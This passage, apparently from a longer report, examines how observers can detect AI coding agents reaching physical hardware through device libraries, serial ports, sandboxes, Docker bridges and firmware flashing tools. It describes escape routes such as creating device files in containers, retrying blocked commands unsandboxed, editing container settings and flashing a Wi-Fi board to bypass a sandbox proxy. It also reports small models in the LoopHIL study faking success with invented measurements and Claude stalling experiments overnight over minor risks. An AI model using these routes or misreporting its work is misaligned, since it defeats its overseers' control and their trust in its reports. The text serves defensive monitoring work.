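Anyone who follows the advice by searching only for `snap7.dll` could miss current versions of python-snap7. Up to version 2, python-snap7 was a thin layer over a compiled library, which on Windows is the file `snap7.dll`. Version 3.0 is a complete rewrite in pure Python. The documentation for version 3.0.0 dates from 18 March 2026, five months before the advisory. An agent that runs `pip install python-snap7` today would normally get a version that never loads `snap7.dll`. The check is still worth running alongside others, because the older versions remain available and the attackers that the agencies describe evidently used the file.

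A search for package names has similar gaps. A check for the exact name "python-snap7" would miss both *pyS7*, described on PyPI as a separate pure-Python library for the same controllers, and *python-snap7-optimized*, a modified copy of python-snap7 with a different install name.

The rewrite also suggests that an agent may have little need for a library. In *Pure Python S7 Protocol Implementation*, the proposal to replace the compiled library, gijzelaerr (2025) explains that Claude helped write the S7 protocol from scratch, using documentation and tests. The maintainer did not own a PLC and asked for volunteers to try the code on real ones. An agent that can help rebuild a library can presumably write the small part of it that a single task requires.

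Some defenders avoid the naming problem by watching the network connection instead. Security Arsenal, a security company, offers a rule that raises an alert when Python, PowerShell or another script-running program connects to port 102. The rule would catch all of these libraries, and hand-written code too, if the script runs on a computer where the rule is active. But python-snap7 exists so that people can connect to their own controllers from Python, and a factory with a Python dashboard would set off the rule constantly. The rule's description is therefore wrong to claim that legitimate S7 traffic never comes from such programs. Security Arsenal labels the rule experimental, and it is an example of what defenders try rather than evidence of how well the method works.

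### When the device library is somewhere else

These checks work only if the device library is on a computer the observer can inspect. If the agent uses a wrapper such as an MCP tool server, the library may be on another machine. Even when the agent and the server run on the same computer, the server's process, not the agent's, loads the library.

Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard could make this arrangement much more common. Until now, getting several instruments to work together has usually taken weeks or months of specialist programming, because each has its own interface. Anthropic developed the standard with the Janelia Research Campus, a biology research centre in Virginia, and opened a research preview to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers on 27 August 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* that the standard also works with other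 companies' models.

Each device gets a driver, which translates between the device's own interface and a small set of common commands. "Read" might get a temperature and "write" might set one. The driver also announces the device in a standard format so agents on the network can find it. People add plain-language descriptions, called tags, for facts the code doesn't contain, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver uses these to generate a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply.

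An agent that has read this file can operate a device it has never come across. It can send commands through MCP, by typing them at a command line, or by writing code. Code suits both long jobs and fast ones. In one test, Claude repeatedly adjusted a laser and checked the beam with a camera until it understood the effect of its adjustments. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command.

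The standard removes most of the information an observer would have gotten from a library's name. A script that controls a centrifuge and one that controls a thermometer could both consist of reads and writes through the same interface. At Tetsuwan Scientific, a laboratory automation company, a written procedure doesn't have to name the machine. A scientist can ask for a sample to spin at 15,000 rpm for five minutes, and the software finds a suitable centrifuge on the network, according to *Model Hardware Standard*, a review of the early projects by the IT company noze.

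### Early results

The most detailed results come from QuEra, a quantum computing company whose lasers must hold an exact frequency. When a laser slips off that frequency, an expert needs 5 to 10 minutes to restore it. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) describes how Claude, working through the standard on about $700,000 of test equipment, developed a program to do this automatically. The program succeeded in 695 of 700 trials, usually within seconds, and recovered from all 43 chance slips during the project. These are QuEra's own figures from one test system, and the company had not yet installed the program on its working quantum computers.

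Carnegie Mellon University used an agent to run a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and cameras across three computers. Anthropic says this made a type of drug-testing experiment about three times faster. The researchers also deliberately introduced six faults, including a missing plate, a disconnected camera and an active emergency stop. According to noze, the system blocked all six before any device moved. This is encouraging, but the test was small and covered only faults the researchers had anticipated.

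Claude's physical understanding was weaker. At the drug company Genentech, it mistook errors caused by bubbles in a sample for software faults and kept retrying the same well, which made more bubbles, until the researchers explained the problem. According to noze, Claude also couldn't diagnose faults in the equipment itself at QuEra. It was also cautious, and some experiments sat paused all night while it waited for a person to approve a step it considered slightly risky.

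Limits in the driver give some protection against such mistakes. QuEra notes that the standard enforces them at the hardware interface, independently of the model. But the limits can only be as good as the information people give the driver, and they don't control who may use the device.

### Where the indicator moves

Under the standard, the driver still needs the device library to communicate with the machine. The library may show up briefly while somebody writes the driver, a job that agents now speed up. At Carnegie Mellon, writing the drivers and the software to coordinate them took about eight hours, according to noze. Someone watching during those hours could see which instruments the project was connecting. In later sessions, the agent would use the finished drivers without revealing the instruments this way. If the manufacturer supplies the driver, the agent's user may never need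 to write one. MBF Bioscience is building support for the standard into ScanImage, its microscope software, and Tecan is doing the same for some of its liquid handlers.

Some drivers would contain no recognisable hardware library. A program controls Carnegie Mellon's robot arm by watching a folder for new job files, so a driver can move the arm by saving a file. The plate reader has no programming interface, so a driver would have to operate the windows and buttons on its screen. A check for hardware imports would find nothing unusual in either driver.

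An observer who can't rely on the agent's imports can check its configuration, which lists the tool servers it can use, and the reference files it opens. An agent that opens the file for a robot arm has probably learned what the arm can do and which settings it may change. Opening that file is closer to preparation than installing a general library, but a careful agent would also open it before a harmless measurement.

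The most useful place to look is a log of the commands that reach the driver. Labeling each command "read" or "write" gives little detail about the device, but it separates measuring from commanding, which an import can't do. If each entry also recorded the device, the setting and the new value, a reviewer would learn more than the import of python-snap7 could show. But the log would record a command only as it happens, so to prevent harm, the driver would have to hold risky writes until someone approves them.

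It isn't clear whether drivers have to keep such a log. When noze looked on 29 August 2026, Anthropic had not published the specification or a written security model. Anthropic plans to open-source the standard after the preview and publish safety guidance with it.

A log of an agent's commands would miss machines that the agent programmed and then left alone. QuEra's finished program runs without any AI, so when a laser slips at night, ordinary code sends the commands. The agent's work ended once it had written and tested that code, which QuEra's staff could read before they used it. For programs like this one, the time to look for signs of a hardware command is while the agent is writing the code, possibly weeks before the command is sent.

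## Serial ports, USB and device files as the gate to hardware

A hardware library can't move anything until the program that loads it has access to a device. On a computer with no board attached, the first line of the servo script, `import pyfirmata`, succeeds, but the second line, which opens the port, fails. For a device on a cable, somebody usually has to provide access by plugging in the board, giving a user account permission to open it, or passing it into the container where the agent works. These steps can leave records, and so can an agent's attempt to use a device it hasn't been given access to.

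### From the cable to an open port

When someone plugs a board into a Linux computer, the kernel, the core of the operating system, reads the identification numbers stored in the device, selects a matching driver and creates the device file. Mark's post *Unable to create a serial symbolic link to a persistent name* includes a log of this for a Z-Wave dongle, a radio stick that controls smart-home equipment. Within a tenth of a second, the kernel detected a new USB device, read vendor number 0658 and product number 0200, and attached the device as ttyACM0.

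A reviewer can learn little about the device from the file's name. "ttyACM" covers any device that carries serial data over USB in one standard way, and the 0 usually means it was the first one the kernel found. The Arduino in the servo example and Mark's dongle both appear under this name, as does a barcode scanner in *Edge IO Node-RED*, a request for help on a manufacturing forum. A reviewer needs the vendor and product numbers in the kernel log to find out what `/dev/ttyACM0` was at a given moment. Even those may not identify the device, because many cheap boards use the same converter chip and report its numbers.

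Ubuntu and related systems assign serial ports to a group called dialout, and normally only its members and the administrator can open them. Other users get the error "Permission denied". The command `sudo usermod -aG dialout alice` adds the user alice to the group, and it takes effect when she next logs in. People often run this command to set up an Arduino on Linux, so it isn't alarming in itself. But it lets alice and any program she runs, including an agent, open every serial port on the computer, even those of devices she plugs in later. Macs and Windows computers normally let any logged-in user open a serial port, so the only barrier there is often whether a device is connected.

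USB devices that don't behave like serial ports have files under `/dev/bus/usb`, which ordinary users usually can't write to. A manufacturer's installer often changes this by adding a rule for udev, the Linux service that names devices and sets their permissions. The rule usually contains the vendor number, so a new rule file is better evidence of which device someone plans to use than membership in the `dialout` group.

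A program with permission opens the file, sets the speed and other options, and writes bytes. Salaün (2026) notes in *Landlock*, the documentation for a Linux feature that lets programs restrict themselves, that Linux checks read and write permission only when a program opens a file. An automatic hold therefore has to act before the program opens the port. Taking alice out of the group afterwards doesn't stop a script that already has the port open, and one process can pass an open file to another. Someone would have to kill the script or unplug the cable.

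Opening a port can also have a physical effect. Many Arduino boards restart when a program opens their port, because the computer then changes the voltage on a control line connected to the board's reset. An agent that opens the port only to read data may interrupt whatever the board was doing.

### Sessions, sandboxes, containers and microVMs

In a plain user session, the agent's commands have the same access to devices as the user. Three common kinds of isolation remove most of that access. An operating-system sandbox restricts particular programs but leaves them on the same system. A container gives programs their own set of files but shares the host's kernel. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, so the host's drivers and device files are outside it.

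| Where the command runs | Serial ports it can see | How a person grants one | Usual error without a grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Linux session | all of them | adds the user to dialout | "Permission denied" |
| Linux sandbox with a minimal `/dev` | none | lets the command run outside the sandbox | "No such file or directory" |
| Container | none | names the device when starting the container | "No such file or directory" |
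| MicroVM | none of the host's | publishes the port over the network | "No such file or directory", or a blocked connection |

The error message can help a reviewer tell whether a device is attached. "Permission denied" normally means the device is there but this user can't open it. "No such file or directory" is ambiguous, because an agent gets the same message whether the sandbox hides the board or no board is plugged in.

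An agent with administrator rights inside a Docker container can create the missing device file with the command `mknod`. It needs only the driver's number, which is 166 for ttyACM devices and 188 for ttyUSB. Opening the new file still fails with "Operation not permitted", because the kernel keeps a separate list of the devices each container can use. An agent that tries this almost certainly means to reach the device, though it may only be trying to finish a job its user asked for.

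The gates are independent, so a program can pass one and still be blocked by another. In *How to access USB device /dev/ttyACM0?*, a developer whose user was already in the dialout group still couldn't reach an Arduino from a snap, a Linux package format that can confine an app to a sandbox. *Cannot access /dev/ttyACM0 from toolbox container* explains that in a container running without administrator rights, the dialout group has a different number from the host's dialout group, so belonging to it doesn't give access to the host's port. Both cases involve ordinary users and would produce failed attempts to open a device.

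Some grants also give broader access than others. A person can give a container one named device, or start it as a "privileged" container with access to the host's devices generally. *feat(orchestration): add usb_passthrough option for service containers*, a proposed code change on GitLab, gives nearly as much access as a privileged container. It shares the whole `/dev` folder and allows every ttyACM and ttyUSB device, including any plugged in later, and it is on by default for one shared service. The change lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a co-author. Because an AI can help write the grant as well as the code that uses it, an observer should also watch for edits to container settings.

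### What a command can see in Claude Code and Codex

Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. On Linux, the sandbox uses the bubblewrap tool. A code change from February 2026, OpenAI's *fix(linux-sandbox): mount /dev in bwrap sandbox (#12081)*, gives each sandboxed command a minimal `/dev` with six standard devices: null, zero, full, random, urandom and tty. The first five discard data, supply zeros or random numbers, or imitate a full disk, and the last is the command's own terminal. None of them is a serial port, so the servo script would fail at its second line. This effect on hardware is a side effect of a change OpenAI made to repair tools such as git that need random numbers.

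On Linux systems that don't support this arrangement, Codex can fall back on Landlock. Vaughan's *Inside the Codex Sandbox* describes that version as allowing reads everywhere but writes only in chosen folders and `/dev/null`. If so, a command could find the Arduino's port and read from it but not send it a message. Opening the port to read could still restart the board.

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user or an administrator turns it on. Anthropic's documentation doesn't mention device files, but on Linux this sandbox also uses bubblewrap. wassname (2026), in *GPU + uv in Claude Code sandbox (Linux/NVIDIA)*, found that it blocked access to the computer's GPUs, and the script offered as a fix adds their device files back after bubblewrap sets up its minimal `/dev`. Serial ports should be missing for the same reason. On a Mac, the documented rules let a sandboxed command read most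 of the disk but write only to certain folders, so the port's file would probably be visible but not writable. Anyone relying on the sandbox on either system should test it, for example by having the agent run `ls /dev` in the sandbox and then try to open a spare board's serial port.

The two products differ when the sandbox can't work. By default, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if a required component is missing, and on native Windows it always runs them without one. On a Mac, Codex won't run a command if the system's sandbox can't enforce the chosen policy, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*.

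Large parts of Claude Code and Codex run outside their sandboxes. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Its file-editing tools follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in a session, have the user's full access. In Codex, MCP servers, app connectors, browser control and approved exceptions have their own controls. MCP servers matter most for hardware. If a user has installed one that drives an Arduino, it can open `/dev/ttyACM0` whenever the agent calls it, even though the agent's own shell commands can't see that file. Chrome can also let a web page open a serial port once the user picks the device from a list, and an agent that controls the screen might be able to pick the device itself.

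A command that fails in the sandbox can also be rerun outside it. If Claude Code runs the servo script in its sandbox and the port is missing, it can ask to run the script again without the sandbox. In the manual permission mode, the user normally sees a prompt titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)", but a rule that already allows the command also approves the retry. A developer who has allowed all commands beginning with `python` would see no prompt, and the servo would turn. Vaughan describes a similar route in Codex, which infers from the error text and exit code whether the sandbox caused a failure and then asks for wider access. Codex could easily misclassify the failure when the sandbox hides a serial port, because the error looks the same as for an unplugged one.

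Cloud sessions normally have no physical connection to the user's hardware, because Anthropic runs them in virtual machines that it manages. An agent can import pyFirmata there and write a working servo program, but the program can't reach the user's Arduino until somebody runs it on a computer connected to the board. Anyone monitoring only the cloud session would see the agent prepare the program but would miss the command to the board. An organisation can also route these sessions to its own computers, and then it is responsible for isolating them. If one of those computers has laboratory instruments attached, a cloud session may be able to reach them.

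### Docker's workflow for ESP32 boards

The ESP32 is a family of cheap microcontroller chips, most with built-in Wi-Fi. In August 2026, the container software company Docker published a workflow for developing ESP32 firmware in which access to the hardware moves from a device file to the network (Docker, 2026).

The workflow starts with an ordinary container on Linux. The option `--device=/dev/ttyUSB0` passes in one serial port, and `--group-add` adds the container's user to the dialout group so that it can open the port. With two boards, the names ttyUSB0 and ttyUSB1 can swap depending on which board the developer plugs in first, and eventually someone flashes the wrong one. Docker's solution uses two udev rules, each tied to the serial number of one board's adapter, to create the fixed names `esp32-experimental` and `esp32-production`.

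A settings file then gives each board to its own container, and inside both containers the board appears as `/dev/ttyUSB0`. A reviewer reading the agent's commands would see the same name whether the agent was flashing the test board or the production one, and would have to check the settings file to tell which it was.

For AI agents, Docker recommends its Docker Sandboxes, which are microVMs. These have no USB passthrough, so the owner runs a small bridge program on the host instead:

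```
esp_rfc2217_server -p 4000 /dev/esp32-experimental
```

The bridge opens the board's device file and makes it available on network port 4000. It uses RFC 2217, a standard for sending serial data and settings such as speed over a network. The owner puts the address, `rfc2217://host.docker.internal:4000`, in the project's instructions for the agent. The agent's tools connect to that address as if it were a local port. The agent can then, without help, write firmware, flash it, read what the board prints and fix the bugs.

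The owner may need to grant a second permission, for network access to port 4000. Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that a sandbox allows a network connection only when a rule matches its destination, and two of the three presets in Docker's *Local policy* block any destination not on a list. Under either of those presets, the owner would have to open the port, but the workflow doesn't show this step. Collabnix's tutorial *network policy* allows access to another local service, and the equivalent command here would be `sbx policy allow network localhost:4000`.

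A person still grants access, but an observer has to look for signs of it elsewhere. The bridge keeps the device file open whether or not the agent is using the board, so a list of open devices no longer shows anything about the agent. The sandbox's network log becomes more useful, and Collabnix shows how to watch it live, with each connection marked as allowed or blocked. RFC 2217 doesn't encrypt anything, so the owner could also record the bytes on their way to the board and tell a sensor reading from a firmware update. Docker's workflow doesn't set up such a recording, and an agent with access to port 4000 can both read sensors and update firmware.

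The owner also decides only once. The agent runs with its permission prompts turned off by design, and Docker writes that "the isolation is the permission system". The agent does not ask for approval before each flash, so publishing the port may be the last natural point for a person to object.

Docker's claim that the agent can reach only the published serial port on the owner's machine is roughly right for hardware but too strong in general. A sandbox usually shares the project folder with the agent, which can change files there that the owner later runs on the host. For example, an agent could add the production board to the settings file, and the owner might start the container without noticing. Any local MCP servers the owner has connected also run on the host. The bridge has no password, so unless a firewall blocks port 4000, other computers on the same network may be able to flash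 the board.

The board can give an agent a way around the sandbox. An agent that can flash an ESP32 can put any program on it, including one that joins a Wi-Fi network and relays messages. The program would need the network's password, but many ESP32 projects keep that in their settings. The sandbox's proxy checks network traffic leaving the microVM but not what the board sends by radio. There is no sign that this has happened, but an owner who relies on network rules to contain an agent should not give it a board with a working Wi-Fi connection.

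The missing USB passthrough is a product decision that could change. Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* already describes an experimental way to give a microVM direct use of a graphics processor, which the owner has to switch on. Docker Desktop, the version for personal computers, doesn't pass USB devices directly to containers either, but Docker points users to USB/IP, which shares a USB device over a network. An observer should check how a virtual machine is configured before concluding that it has no access to hardware.

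### What an attempt to open a device reveals

An attempt to open a device the agent has no permission to use is usually stronger evidence than an import. Many programs import a serial library and never use it, but a program that tries to open a port is at least looking for a device. With Docker's two boards, for example, an agent might have permission to use the experimental board on port 4000, while the log shows a blocked connection to port 4001, where the owner has published the production board. The agent's imports and packages would be the same for both boards, so only the blocked connection shows that it tried to reach the production board.

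Still, most failed attempts are probably mistakes. The barcode scanner's owner got "Permission denied" on their own device. Some attempts come from programs other than the agent. ModemManager, a service on many Linux computers, may open a newly attached serial device to find out whether it is a modem, so a monitor has to check which process opened the port.

The agent's next step is more revealing than the failure. An agent that stops and asks the user for access is behaving as it should. One that changes the file's permissions, creates its own device file, looks for an MCP server with access or tries to loosen the sandbox from inside is much more committed to reaching the device. Claude Code prevents sandboxed commands from changing its settings files or its list of MCP servers, because a command that could edit them might give itself more access. A blocked write to one of those files soon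 after a failed attempt to open a port deserves a person's attention.

Failed attempts to open a device are easy to miss. The operating system's list of open files shows only the successful ones. Linux's audit system can also record failures, but an administrator has to add a rule for this in advance. The agent's transcript will often include the error message, unless the script catches the error and continues without reporting it.

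The absence of a sandbox is weak evidence that an agent is preparing to command hardware. Claude Code runs without one by default, and Anthropic recommends running some tools, including Docker's commands, outside the sandbox because they don't work inside it. wassname's fix for the graphics processors is a short script that runs in place of the sandbox launcher, adds permissions and then calls the real launcher. This would look suspicious in a log, but it was only meant to let ordinary computing work run. The setup in Docker's guide for embedded developers turns off the permission prompts but adds the microVM. People who work with hardware therefore have good reasons to loosen some controls. Loosening a control in the middle of a session is stronger evidence, especially if the change follows a failed attempt to open a port and exempts only the command that failed.

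### Devices that need no local permission

A device already on the network has no device file, group or cable to check. The short Siemens script can run in an ordinary user session and needs only a working network connection to try to reach the controller at 10.0.0.5. If the controller has no password of its own, nothing on the agent's computer blocks the script.

A sandbox with network rules can restore the gate. In Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, commands can reach the network only through a proxy. python-snap7 connects directly, so the script would fail even if the user had allowed the controller's address. Codex runs with network access off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. In a Docker sandbox with a default-deny preset, the owner would have to allow 10.0.0.5 on port 102 specifically. *claude-sandbox*, an independent tool for running Claude Code, blocks private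 networks by default to keep a hijacked session from reaching laboratory devices its owner hasn't listed. A blocked connection to port 102 would also be stronger evidence that a script was trying to reach a controller than a failed attempt to open `/dev/ttyACM0`, because S7 controllers listen on port 102, while `/dev/ttyACM0` could be a barcode scanner.

A sandbox may block some wireless connections to hardware and not others. Many drones accept MAVLink messages over UDP, which sends data without first setting up a connection. Claude Code's sandbox blocks UDP, and Docker's does by default, so an agent inside either couldn't fly such a drone directly, even if the computer were on the drone's Wi-Fi. Bluetooth is harder to block. On Linux, a program usually reaches a Bluetooth device by sending requests to a system service through a Unix socket, a local connection between programs. Claude Code's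 Linux sandbox blocks these sockets only if the user has installed an optional filter.

Network rules help least with devices that people control through a company's servers. The agent switches the greenhouse fan through Arduino's server and never connects to the fan itself, so blocking private networks does not stop it. Its access depends on the user's sign-in, and a server can give that sign-in control of far more devices than the user expects, as Azdoufal found with his vacuum's security token.

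## Firmware flashing tools and debug probes

Flashing replaces a device's own program, so it can matter much more than turning a servo or switching a greenhouse fan, which leaves the program unchanged. In *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote firmware for a simulated water tank. The firmware had to start the pump when the level fell below 30 and stop it when the level rose above 80 or no fresh reading arrived for a second. An agent that can flash such a controller can leave those rules out, on purpose or by mistake, while an agent that can only send it messages has to work within them.

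The new program also stays in the device, so killing the agent's script or unplugging the cable does not stop it. A faulty program may prevent the device from starting, which engineers call bricking.

### How a new program gets into a chip

Some flashing tools rely on a bootloader, a small program already on the chip that accepts new firmware over a serial or USB cable. esptool works this way with the ESP32 and other Espressif chips. dfu-util does the same for devices that support DFU, a USB standard for firmware upgrades.

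Other tools need a debug probe, an adapter that connects to the chip's debugging pins. probe-rs can use a probe to halt the processor, run its program one step at a time, and read or write any part of its memory. A probe can often reach a chip whose firmware no longer works, and OpenOCD's *Flash Commands* notes that people often use such tools to rescue bricked boards. avrdude, the usual tool for the AVR chips in many Arduino boards, can work through a bootloader or a separate programming adapter.

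| Tool | Usual target | Copies memory out | Writes a new program |
|---|---|---|---|
| esptool | Espressif chips | `read-flash` | `write-flash` |
| avrdude | AVR chips | `-U flash:r:file` | `-U flash:w:file` |
| dfu-util | USB devices with DFU | `-U file` | `-D file` |
| OpenOCD | many chips, through a probe | `flash read_bank` | `program` |
| pyOCD | Arm Cortex-M chips, through a probe | `savemem`, inside `commander` | `load` |
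| probe-rs | Arm, RISC-V and Xtensa chips, through a probe | `read` | `run` or `download` |
| J-Link Commander | chips on a SEGGER J-Link probe | `SaveBin` | `LoadFile` |

These tools all flash a chip in much the same steps. The tool first identifies the chip. avrdude checks the signature stored in the chip, and esptool checks that the firmware file suits the chip it has found. Writing to flash memory can only turn 1s into 0s, so the tool next erases every block the new program will use, which sets all the bits to 1. On Espressif chips, it erases 4,096 bytes at a time. It then writes the program, compares the chip's contents with the file, and restarts the chip. A sample log in Silicon Labs' *Device Flashing Commands* shows the erase, write, verify and restart steps for a 2,812-byte program called "blink".

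A monitor has to stop a flash before the erase begins. If it kills the tool between erasing and writing, the chip has no complete program, and a machine that was working may not start again until someone reflashes it.

A completed flash is unusually good evidence that the agent reached a device, because flashing normally fails unless a chip identifies itself and the chip's contents match the file. The servo script, by contrast, never gets a reply from the servo. The match only proves that the right bytes arrived, and the program may still do the wrong thing.

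### From reading a number to burning a fuse

The mildest action is reading an identifier. The command `esptool flash-id` reports the manufacturer and size of the board's flash memory, and people often run it just to check a cable. It doesn't change the memory's contents, but esptool normally restarts the chip to reach the bootloader, so whatever the board was controlling stops for a moment.

In Espressif's *Basic Commands*, a single `read-flash` command can save a device's whole flash memory to a file. Careful engineers do this before flashing new firmware so that they can restore the old version. But the file may also contain Wi-Fi passwords or a company's unpublished program, and an agent could modify it. Zulali's agents copied the software from the Jeep's computer before they changed its fuel setting. A reviewer would learn more from what the agent does with the file than from the copying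 itself.

Flashing a new program is usually reversible if somebody has the old one and a way to load it, but it can destroy other data too. On older AVR chips, avrdude can erase the whole chip before it writes, which also wipes saved settings unless the owner has protected them. A machine could lose its calibration this way even if the update succeeds.

Espressif's chips contain eFuses, single bits that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. Manufacturers set, or "burn", these bits to turn on features such as secure boot, which makes a chip accept only firmware signed with a particular key. An agent that used the wrong key could permanently lock the owner out of the device. The tool for burning eFuses, described in Espressif's *espefuse*, requires the user to type BURN before it continues, but an agent can do this as easily as a person, and the option `--do-not-confirm` skips the step.

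A fuse command in a log may indicate a reversible or permanent change, depending on the chip. AVRDUDE's *Option Descriptions* describes the fuses in an AVR chip as ordinary settings that a programmer can read and rewrite. A rule that raises an alert on every fuse command would treat a reversible change to an Arduino like a permanent change to an ESP32. It would also flag practice runs, since espefuse has a virtual mode that works without a chip.

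"Upload" is even more misleading because its meaning reverses between tools. In Arduino's command-line tool, `upload` writes a program to the board. In dfu-util (2021), uploading means reading firmware from the device, and downloading means writing it. The `-U` option reads in dfu-util, but in avrdude it can read, write or verify, depending on one letter later in the command. A monitor therefore needs separate rules for each tool.

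Options that turn off a protection are worth flagging in any tool. esptool stops if the firmware is for a different chip, and if secure boot is active, it won't erase the chip or overwrite the bootloader. `--force` overrides all of these checks. avrdude's `-F` overrides the signature check, and it has an innocent use because that check sometimes fails on a chip that otherwise works. An agent that repeats a refused command with `--force` is taking a risk that the owner should probably decide on, even if the board belongs to the user and the task is harmless.

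### Why the tool's presence says little

esptool often runs with no chip attached. Its `elf2image` command converts a compiled program into a file that a chip can start from, and ESP-IDF, Espressif's development framework, does this as part of an ordinary build. An agent that only checks whether a project compiles will therefore run esptool. espefuse comes with esptool, so almost everyone who can flash an ESP32 also has the tool for burning its fuses. Having a tool doesn't always mean being able to write with it, either. SEGGER's *UM08003 JFlash* explains that J-Flash, another program for J-Link probes, can read from a device without a licence but can't program one.

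An agent can also flash a board without naming a flashing tool in its commands. The command `cargo run` starts almost any Rust program, but one setting in a project file makes it flash a board through probe-rs. In cases like this, checking the list of running processes helps, because the flashing program still has to start. *Codex CLI for Embedded and IoT Development* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a tool server included in ESP-IDF 6.0 that lets agents build firmware, flash it to a board and monitor the board. When an agent uses this server, the log may contain only a tool call.

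A monitor can miss flashing that is done by copying a file. esptool can package firmware in a format called UF2. A second Espressif board running a bridge program appears on the computer as a USB drive, and when somebody copies the UF2 file to that drive, the bridge flashes the target. The monitor would record a file being copied to what looks like a memory stick.

A reviewer can usually learn more from a command's target than from the tool. With Docker's two ESP32 boards, a reviewer who saw a port named `esp32-production` would know almost everything they need to know. The computer that sends the command may have no device attached, because avrdude accepts a network address in place of a local port, and pyOCD and probe-rs can share a probe over a network.

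A serial number in a flashing command does not always identify the chip being flashed. Silicon Labs' tool selects a J-Link by the probe's own serial number, so if a technician moves the probe's cable from a test board to a working machine, the same command will go to the machine. A serial number given to dfu-util identifies the device itself. dfu-util can run without one when only one suitable device is connected, but if there are several, it stops and prompts the user to choose.

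### What agents can now do with these tools

*Using Codex with Hardware In The Loop for Microcontrollers* (tsp, 2026) is a first-hand account of connecting Codex to an ATmega2560, an AVR chip, and having it write firmware that communicates over Modbus. The instructions listed the permitted tools, named one port for flashing and another for the Modbus connection, and restricted editing to a single folder. Codex then repeatedly wrote code, compiled it, ran unit tests, flashed the board with `gmake flash`, and sent the board Modbus messages from short pySerial scripts that it wrote as it went.

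At one point the author noticed that a new device address took effect immediately instead of after a restart. Codex flashed diagnostic versions that logged the pending and active addresses, corrected the code, and confirmed on the board that the old address stayed in use until the restart. The author only watched the terminal. The author described the project as small and easy, but even this legitimate session involved so much flashing that a rule flagging every flash would have fired throughout.

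The pattern of flashes is more useful than their number. Many flashes of one board, with code changes and tests in between, suggest development. One file flashed to many devices looks more like a rollout, where a mistake affects all of them. The instructions in this case are also a good record of authorisation. They name the port Codex may flash through, so a flash through any other port would have stood out at once.

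*LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from tests of six Anthropic and OpenAI models on four radio tasks. The easiest was to transmit a plain signal at a set frequency and power. The hardest was to write and flash firmware for a small tag that communicates by reflecting another transmitter's signal, and to get a commercial receiver to accept 500 of the tag's packets. Such firmware can compile, flash and run without an error and still fail, because a timer that is off by half a percent makes the receiver reject every packet.

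Each model attempted each task once in its vendor's coding agent and once through LoopHIL, a set of ready-made tools, expert notes and automatic checks. Completion rose from 13 of 24 runs (54%) to 19 (79%) with LoopHIL, and on the hardest task from one run in six (17%) to five (83%). The agents had the same hardware attached in both conditions, so the improvement came from the tools, notes and checks, not from putting hardware in the loop, as Shah and colleagues claim. The percentages for the hardest task are uncertain because there were only six runs per condition, but no model failed a task with LoopHIL that it had completed without it.

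LoopHIL also enforced safety limits in code. On the plain-signal task, agents without it transmitted at up to about 19 decibels (roughly 80 times) above the requested power. Every run through LoopHIL kept to the requested power, regardless of the model's output. These limits are probably weaker for firmware the agents write, because LoopHIL calculates the tag's emissions from settings declared in that firmware. If the firmware used a different frequency from the declared one, it might pass the check before the flash, and only a later measurement would reveal the mismatch.

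In LoopHIL, the agent's own Python scripts run in a sandbox with no USB, serial or network access, so checking them for hardware imports would reveal little. LoopHIL's logs are better evidence because they record every device action and the hash of every program it flashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, which a reviewer can use later to prove which version went into the device.

The agents' own reports were much less reliable. When the two smallest models couldn't finish a task, they often claimed success anyway, by writing in the expected answer or generating a "measurement" in software. This happened in seven runs without LoopHIL and four with it. So an agent's statement that it has flashed and tested a board isn't good evidence that it interacted with one. The tool's output is better evidence, and a separate measurement of the device is better still.

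García-Carrasco and colleagues studied how well agents write firmware without a physical board. Their agents wrote programs for an ESP32 chip emulated in QEMU and connected to a simulation of the machinery. The five tasks ranged from the water tank to a filtering system that must filter, settle and drain in the right order and recover from disturbances. Seven models attempted every task three times under each of four levels of feedback, for a total of 420 runs. In the main condition, an agent could build, test and run its firmware as often as it liked within an hour, but it could submit only once and never saw the tests that decided the result.

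| Model | Passed, main condition | Passed, one blind attempt |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 14 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| qwen3.5-27B | 9 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 8 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| qwen3.5-2B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The strongest model, which OpenAI has since replaced with better ones, passed 13 times out of 15 in the blind condition, where it had a single submission and none of the supplied testing tools. An observer who waits for repeated builds and failed tests may therefore see little before a working program is ready to flash. qwen3.5-27B ran on one consumer graphics card, so a person could use it for this work without leaving a record with an AI company.

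The benchmark also shows how an agent can accidentally omit a safety rule. The agent may confirm that the pump starts at the low level and stops at the high one, but never test what happens when the readings stop. If it then flashed a real controller, the tool would verify every byte of a program that leaves the pump running after the sensor fails. A reviewer would see passing tests and a flash log with no errors, and would need the original requirements to notice the fault.

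### Nearly identical commands with different purposes

Suppose an agent runs this command:

```
dfu-util -a 0 -s 0x08000000:leave -D firmware.bin
```

A flashing command can write `firmware.bin` to the start of a chip's flash memory and then start the new program. The chip could be on a hobby board on the user's desk or in the flight controller of someone else's drone. Many hobby boards and flight controllers use STM32 chips from STMicroelectronics, which in update mode normally report the same USB vendor and product numbers, 0483 and df11, whatever board they are on. The command and the device's entry in a list of USB devices are therefore the same in both cases.

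A firmware file can show what kind of machine it is for, since it may contain the name of autopilot software such as ArduPilot. If the agent built the firmware from source, a reviewer can compare that source with the published version to see whether the agent removed a height limit or the automatic return on low battery. But drone owners often flash and modify their own controllers, so even a missing limit doesn't show that the drone belongs to someone else.

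The computer's history gives limited evidence of who owns the board. If the kernel log shows the same serial number on most days for a month, the board is probably the user's. A drone that first appears ten minutes before the flash could be borrowed, stolen or new. The reviewer would have to read the conversation or ask the user to find out.

In a factory, ownership is usually clear and the question is whether anyone planned the change. Imagine a plant where ESP32 boards control the conveyor belts, and each board's serial port is available over the network through the kind of bridge Docker describes. An agent updates one of them:

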